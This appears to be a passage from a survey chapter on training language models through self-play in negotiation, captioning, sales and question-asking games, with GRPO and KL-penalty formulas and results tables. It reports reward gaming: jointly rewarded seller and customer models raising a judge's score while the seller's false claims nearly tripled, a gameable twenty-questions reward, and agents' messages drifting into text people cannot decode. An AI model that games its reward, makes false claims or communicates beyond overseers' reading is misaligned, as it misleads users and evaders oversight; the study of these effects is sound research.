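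In the newest work on zero-shot coordination, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to play the games with independently written partners. The models could test each program only with copies of itself. In one kitchen of a harder *Overcooked* test, conventional self-play agents had scored 172 with their training partners and 36 in cross-play. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with themselves and 191 in cross-play. Self-play feedback therefore doesn't have to produce private habits if the learner is capable and is told to work with unfamiliar partners.

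Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written description of conventions that human Hanabi players use. The resulting programs played better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier methods did. When the team used the programs to guide self-play, the agents also got the best scores when paired with bots trained on more than 147,000 human games. Like the recorded human dialogues for Q-Bot and A-Bot, the written conventions specify which of many workable codes to use. But these tests involved no live human players, who might misremember a convention or change their approach during a game.

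Researchers still rely heavily on cross-play because tests with people are slow and expensive. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) trains agents with simulated partners that have human-like limits on perception and movement. These agents match the strongest alternatives in cross-play. A planned study with people would test whether cross-play ranks agents in the same order as tests with human partners do.

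## The same training loop with large language models

A large language model has learned from far more text than the 68,000 recorded dialogues that taught Q-Bot and A-Bot their English. Two such models can start a question game in fluent language after reading the rules, without any dialogues recorded for the task, but they may still play badly. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), GPT-3.5 negotiated with a copy of itself and reached a valid agreement in only 6.8 percent of games. Two openly available models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored points too rarely to improve from their first round of games.

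A fluent start also doesn't guarantee that the agents keep to English. *GlossoGen* (2026) uses GPT-2, an older model trained on English text, to measure how predictable the messages between language-model agents are. When the agents were under time pressure and had access to a postmortem, their messages became less like English from round to round. The paper argues that most people would struggle to decode the messages from the successful runs.

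### Imitating the best games

Liao and colleagues used the negotiation game described earlier, in which two players divide books, hats and balls without knowing each other's values. Let X be what the first player's share is worth to that player, and Y what the second player's share is worth to the second. The first player's reward is

R₁ = X + λ · Y

and the second player's is Y + λ · X. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = −1 it is strictly competitive, and λ = 0 gives the original game, in which the players' interests partly conflict.

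Training repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. One model plays 500 games against itself, with a different prompt for each side.
2. Each game produces two records, one from each player's point of view, with that player's score.
3. The program calculates the average score and discards every record that isn't above it.
4. The model trains on the remaining records by imitation, as in supervised pretraining.

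This amounts to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for above-average games and 0 for all others. At first the average is below one point because most games end without a deal, so almost any game that ends in a deal is above average. The first round therefore mainly teaches the model to reach a deal.

Sixty crowd workers played 1,175 games with models from different stages of training. A perfect pair would average 15 points in the cooperative game and 7.5 per player in the original one.

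| | Cooperative, with itself | Cooperative, with people | Original, with itself | Original, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before self-play | 0.7 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Highest score reported after self-play | 12.1 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Agreement before self-play | 6.8% | 32.7% | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| Agreement after ten rounds of training | 91.0% | 64.0% | 96.4% | 76.5% |

The gains carried over to people, whereas the reward-trained negotiator of 2017 had done slightly worse with people than its imitation-only version. But GPT-3.5 had a lot of room to improve, and it mostly learned how to reach a deal. Among the original games with people that ended in agreement, scores did not rise during training (correlation −0.04). Imitating games played by the stronger model GPT-4 was nearly as effective. It brought the cooperative score with people to 11.0, and self-play then raised it only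 to 11.7.

With people, the model's cooperative score peaked before the tenth round and then fell, even though the model was still writing English. An agreement rate of 64 percent implies an average of at most about 0.64 × 15 = 9.6 points by then, although the model still agreed with itself in 91 percent of games. One likely cause is that dialogues grew much longer during training; the cooperative reward doesn't penalise long messages. Liao and colleagues saw people fail to read overly long messages in full and then submit proposals that didn't match.

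Liao and colleagues also report that self-play made dialogues less diverse, but their word counts show this only for the original game. In that game, dialogues got shorter and the vocabulary shrank, while in the cooperative game the vocabulary stayed the same or grew. Messages also became more reliable. According to GPT-4, the share of messages in the cooperative game that misstated values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted an agreement fell from 24 to 4 percent.

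In the strictly competitive game, the model learned to reach agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. SPIRAL trains reasoning with zero-sum games, which don't require the players to understand each other.

### Group-relative policy gradients

Training a model to imitate only the best games gives a narrow win the same weight as a perfect game and ignores failures. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, uses the whole range of scores. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains that this removes the need for a second network to predict the reward.

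If attempt g earns the reward R_g, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the attempt's advantage is

A_g = (R_g − μ) / σ

Suppose a model plays the same negotiation four times and scores 10, 4, 4 and 2. The mean is 5, and the standard deviation is √((25 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4) = 3.

| Score | Imitation of above-average games | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Copy | +5 | +1.67 |
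| 4 | Ignore | −1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | Ignore | −1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | Ignore | −3 | −1.00 |

Every word the model wrote in the first game becomes more probable, and every word in the other three becomes less probable. If all four scores were the same, the model would learn nothing from the group. Dividing by σ also means that scores of 0.10, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02 give exactly the same advantages, so trivial differences can count as much as large ones.

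The full objective, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, write it for dialogue, is

J = E[Σ_w min(ρ_w · A, clip(ρ_w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

The sum covers only the learning agent's words, not its partner's. The ratio ρ_w is the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model played the game. The "clip" function keeps this ratio within a fixed range, which limits how much a single batch of games can change the model. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a word from the 10-point game by more than 20 percent doesn't improve the objective any further, and neither does lowering the probability of a word from the 2-point game by more than 20 percent.

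The last term is the reference-model penalty. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and this copy. The penalty discourages language drift without requiring human sentences for the task.

In the earlier example, the reward pushes p, the probability that A-Bot calls a red bus "red", down at a rate of 0.8. Suppose the reference model says "red" with probability 0.9. The penalty then pushes p up at the rate

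β · (ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(p/(1 − p)))

With β = 1, the reward and the penalty balance at p = 0.80. With β = 0.2, they balance at p = 0.14, so A-Bot usually says "blue". Wang and colleagues use β = 0.02, although the right value depends on the scale of the rewards, which GRPO changes. The penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes along with its English. In the game with two cartoon scenes, training on reward made a speaker less successful with people, and such a penalty recovered only part of the loss.

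Sullivan and Koller prove that training only on the correctness of final answers puts no limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does limit it. In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than imitation when the task required behaviour the original model couldn't produce. Separate training runs from the same model also drifted in different directions. These results concern a model's written reasoning, which no partner has to understand, so drift may be weaker in a dialogue with a fixed partner.

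### When both players learn

In *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, Dutta and Dukkipati (2025) trained both players in a game they call LoGIC. The speaker describes a photograph in at most 32 tokens, and the listener has to find it among 1,250 without asking questions. Both players' reward is the probability that the listener assigns to the right photograph. The speaker learns by a variant of GRPO, with five captions per photograph, and the listener by exact gradients.

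Their published formula for the speaker has no reference-model penalty. It also has an odd baseline, the sum of the rewards credited to all the words in the caption. This sum is larger than the reward for any single word, so the formula would make every word less probable, especially in the best captions. The baseline is probably a mistake in the write-up, since training did improve the captions.

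When the speaker was Qwen-VL, a pretrained model that handles images and text, the game raised its BLEU-4 score against human captions from 27.8 to 29.0. (The abstract gives a rise from 44 to 46, which matches none of the scores in the results table.) Dutta and Dukkipati also tried a smaller speaker, made from a pretrained image network and GPT-2, with new connecting layers that first learned from a small set of captioned photographs. Its results depended heavily on the game:

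| Language model in the listener | Photographs to choose from | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) | 1,250 | 31.2 |
| Phi-2 | 400 | 23.9 |
| Phi-2 | 150 | 15.0 |
| Phi-2 | 50 | 9.1 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 3.4 |
| GPT-2-medium (355 million parameters) | – | 0.6 |

With only 15 photographs, the speaker learned only to name colours in the foreground or background, which was often enough to win. With the weaker listener, the captions were gibberish, yet the true photograph was among the listener's top ten choices in 80 percent of games. So a pretrained speaker can still develop a private code with a partner that is also learning. A stronger listener may help because it already understands ordinary descriptions, so they earn a reward sooner than strange ones. BLEU roughly measures how similar the captions are to human ones, but no people tried to identify photographs from them.

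Wang and colleagues also train both sides, but as separate models with separate rewards. Their method, isolated bilateral reinforcement learning (IB-RL), computes advantages and model updates separately for each role. To keep training stable, the agents sometimes train with older versions of their partner, and one learns more slowly than the other. Without these two measures, the agent's rewards in a sales task collapsed after about 25 iterations, and its language decayed into repetitive templates.

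In the negotiation game with λ = 0, Wang and colleagues compared IB-RL with training against a frozen partner. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter agents reached an agreement.

| Training | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen-3.5-9B as partner | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro as partner | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
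| IB-RL, first agent | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| IB-RL, second agent | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent trained against a frozen partner learns to exploit that partner's habits. The first row supports this, but the second is less clear, because that agent did just as well with the unfamiliar GLM-5.2. It may have done poorly with a copy of itself partly because two equally demanding negotiators got stuck. The IB-RL agents also formed habits specific to each other, since they reached agreement far more often with each other than with copies of themselves, but they still worked well with both unfamiliar models.

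In the sales task, a seller phones a customer and asks to add them on the messaging app WeChat. The seller doesn't know the customer's budget or concerns. DeepSeek V4 Pro judges both sides, rewarding the seller mainly for the outcome and the customer for behaving realistically. In the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, and each seller called every customer three separate times. The seller trained together with the customer succeeded at least once with 89.6 percent of customers, compared with 84.6 percent for the best seller trained against a frozen customer and 62.8 percent for one trained by imitation alone. The results for two and three successes imply that 58.9 percent of its individual calls succeeded, compared with 52.9 percent for the best seller trained against a frozen customer.

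When Wang and colleagues gave both roles a shared reward, the 89.6 percent fell to 38.0 percent, and the seller's rate of false claims rose from 8.5 to 23.9 percent. They found that the two models had settled into patterns that raised the reward without making the seller more successful. This result is weak evidence against shared rewards in cooperative games, because the seller and customer have conflicting interests and can raise their reward by impressing a judge. Q-Bot and A-Bot's shared reward is a measured distance, which they can't raise that way.

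No people played either game. Two annotators read 200 of the sales calls, and each agreed with the recorded outcome in 92 percent of them, which supports the success rates. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure readability, and a higher success rate for the seller doesn't necessarily benefit the customer.

### Training only the questioner

As in GuessWhat?!, three recent studies train a questioner against a frozen answerer. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) uses the game of twenty questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) teaches an assistant when to ask what an ambiguous query means. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant to find out which image a user wants.

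| | Auzina and colleagues | Berant and colleagues | Pranav M R and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the questioner | A word | The intended meaning of a query | 1 to 15 details of an image |
| Questioner | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
| Frozen answerer | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Training | GRPO, with separate advantages for each turn | Imitation of the best dialogues | Policy gradient, with rewards compared within groups of 32 |
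| Measure | Words guessed | Accuracy on ambiguous general-knowledge queries (0–100) | Hidden details recovered |
| Baseline | 13.3% (imitation), 24.4% (reward for the outcome only) | 16.4 (trained to answer directly) | 27.7% (original model) |
| Result | 33.7% | 19.9 | 78.2% |
| Tested with people | No | No | Yes |

Auzina and colleagues reward each question by how much the answer helps, much as Das and colleagues did. Let bₜ be the probability that the questioner assigns to the secret word after turn t. The reward for the turn is

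rₜ = r_end + λ · max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0) + r_p

where r_end is the reward for the final outcome and r_p contains penalties for redundancy, wrong formatting and extra turns. The weight λ, unrelated to the one in the negotiation game, is 0.1.

The image game's reward counts both gains and losses, so its sum depends only on the starting and final values, whereas this reward counts only gains. If the probability goes from 1 percent to 4, back to 1 and up to 4 again, the changes in log b add up to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, but the reward counts 2.77. A questioner could in principle collect extra reward by lowering the probability and then raising it again. The reward's small weight and the penalties reduce this incentive, and training went worse when Auzina and colleagues counted the losses. Their method reduced repeated questions faster than rewarding only the outcome did.

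They also tested the trained questioner with other answerers. It guessed 35.7 percent of words with its original answerer, 31.2 percent with a larger Qwen model and 37.6 percent with DeepSeek V3.2, so it evidently doesn't depend on a private code with one partner. However, nobody rated the questions for readability. The skill also carried over to other tasks. In a simulated customer-service task, the 4-billion-parameter questioner beat the version rewarded only for the outcome by 11.1 percentage points.

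Berant and colleagues add the cost of a conversation to the reward:

R = accuracy − α · (clarifying questions) − β · (words in the answer)

For example, "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could refer to the men's or the women's team. The assistant can guess, answer for both teams or ask. If asking would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, asking is worthwhile at α = 2 but not at α = 20. The assistant gets α and β as part of its input. This β is unrelated to the weight of the reference-model penalty.

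A lucky guess can earn the highest reward in a single dialogue, so Berant and colleagues find the sequence of actions with the best average reward over all the query's meanings before choosing dialogues to imitate. After training, the assistant asked a question in 54.8 percent of cases when there was no penalty for asking and 18.3 percent when the penalty, α, was 20. The same model without training asked more often as the penalty rose. The penalty per word could also discourage the long messages that people failed to read in the cooperative negotiation game. But the penalties are fixed numbers, and no people judged whether the resulting dialogues suited them.

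*Clarification as Supervision* (2025) trains the side that sees the picture, a captioning model that describes images to a frozen text-only model. A request for clarification shows that the description left out something the text-only model needed. The captioning model learns to include such details from the start, but it learns what one particular model needs, which may differ from what a person would want to know.

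The study by Pranav M R and colleagues is the closest to the image-guessing game with a human answerer. For training, they take a detailed description of a photograph, remove some of the details and rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own description of the image. Another language model judges what share of the missing details this description contains, and that share is the assistant's reward.

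Without any questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6 percent of the missing details, compared with 14.8 percent for the untrained model. The improvement from 27.7 to 78.2 percent therefore came from the dialogue, not from better guessing.

The trained assistant's questions were also 22 to 37 words longer on average when both versions asked the same number. In a test where the assistant decided when to stop asking, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 percentage points. After adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final description, the gain fell to 6 to 17 points, and one of the four comparisons was no longer significant. This adjustment probably understates the benefit of training, because a good question can prompt a longer and more informative answer. But some of the gain may come from fitting more into each question.

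In the human study, 76 people took part in 456 sessions. Each person saw a target photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Half of each person's sessions used the trained assistant and half used the original model. With the trained assistant, people got images significantly closer to the target, answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time overall. The better images and shorter sessions suggest that people answered fewer questions because the trained assistant's questions were more useful, rather than because they tired of its longer questions.
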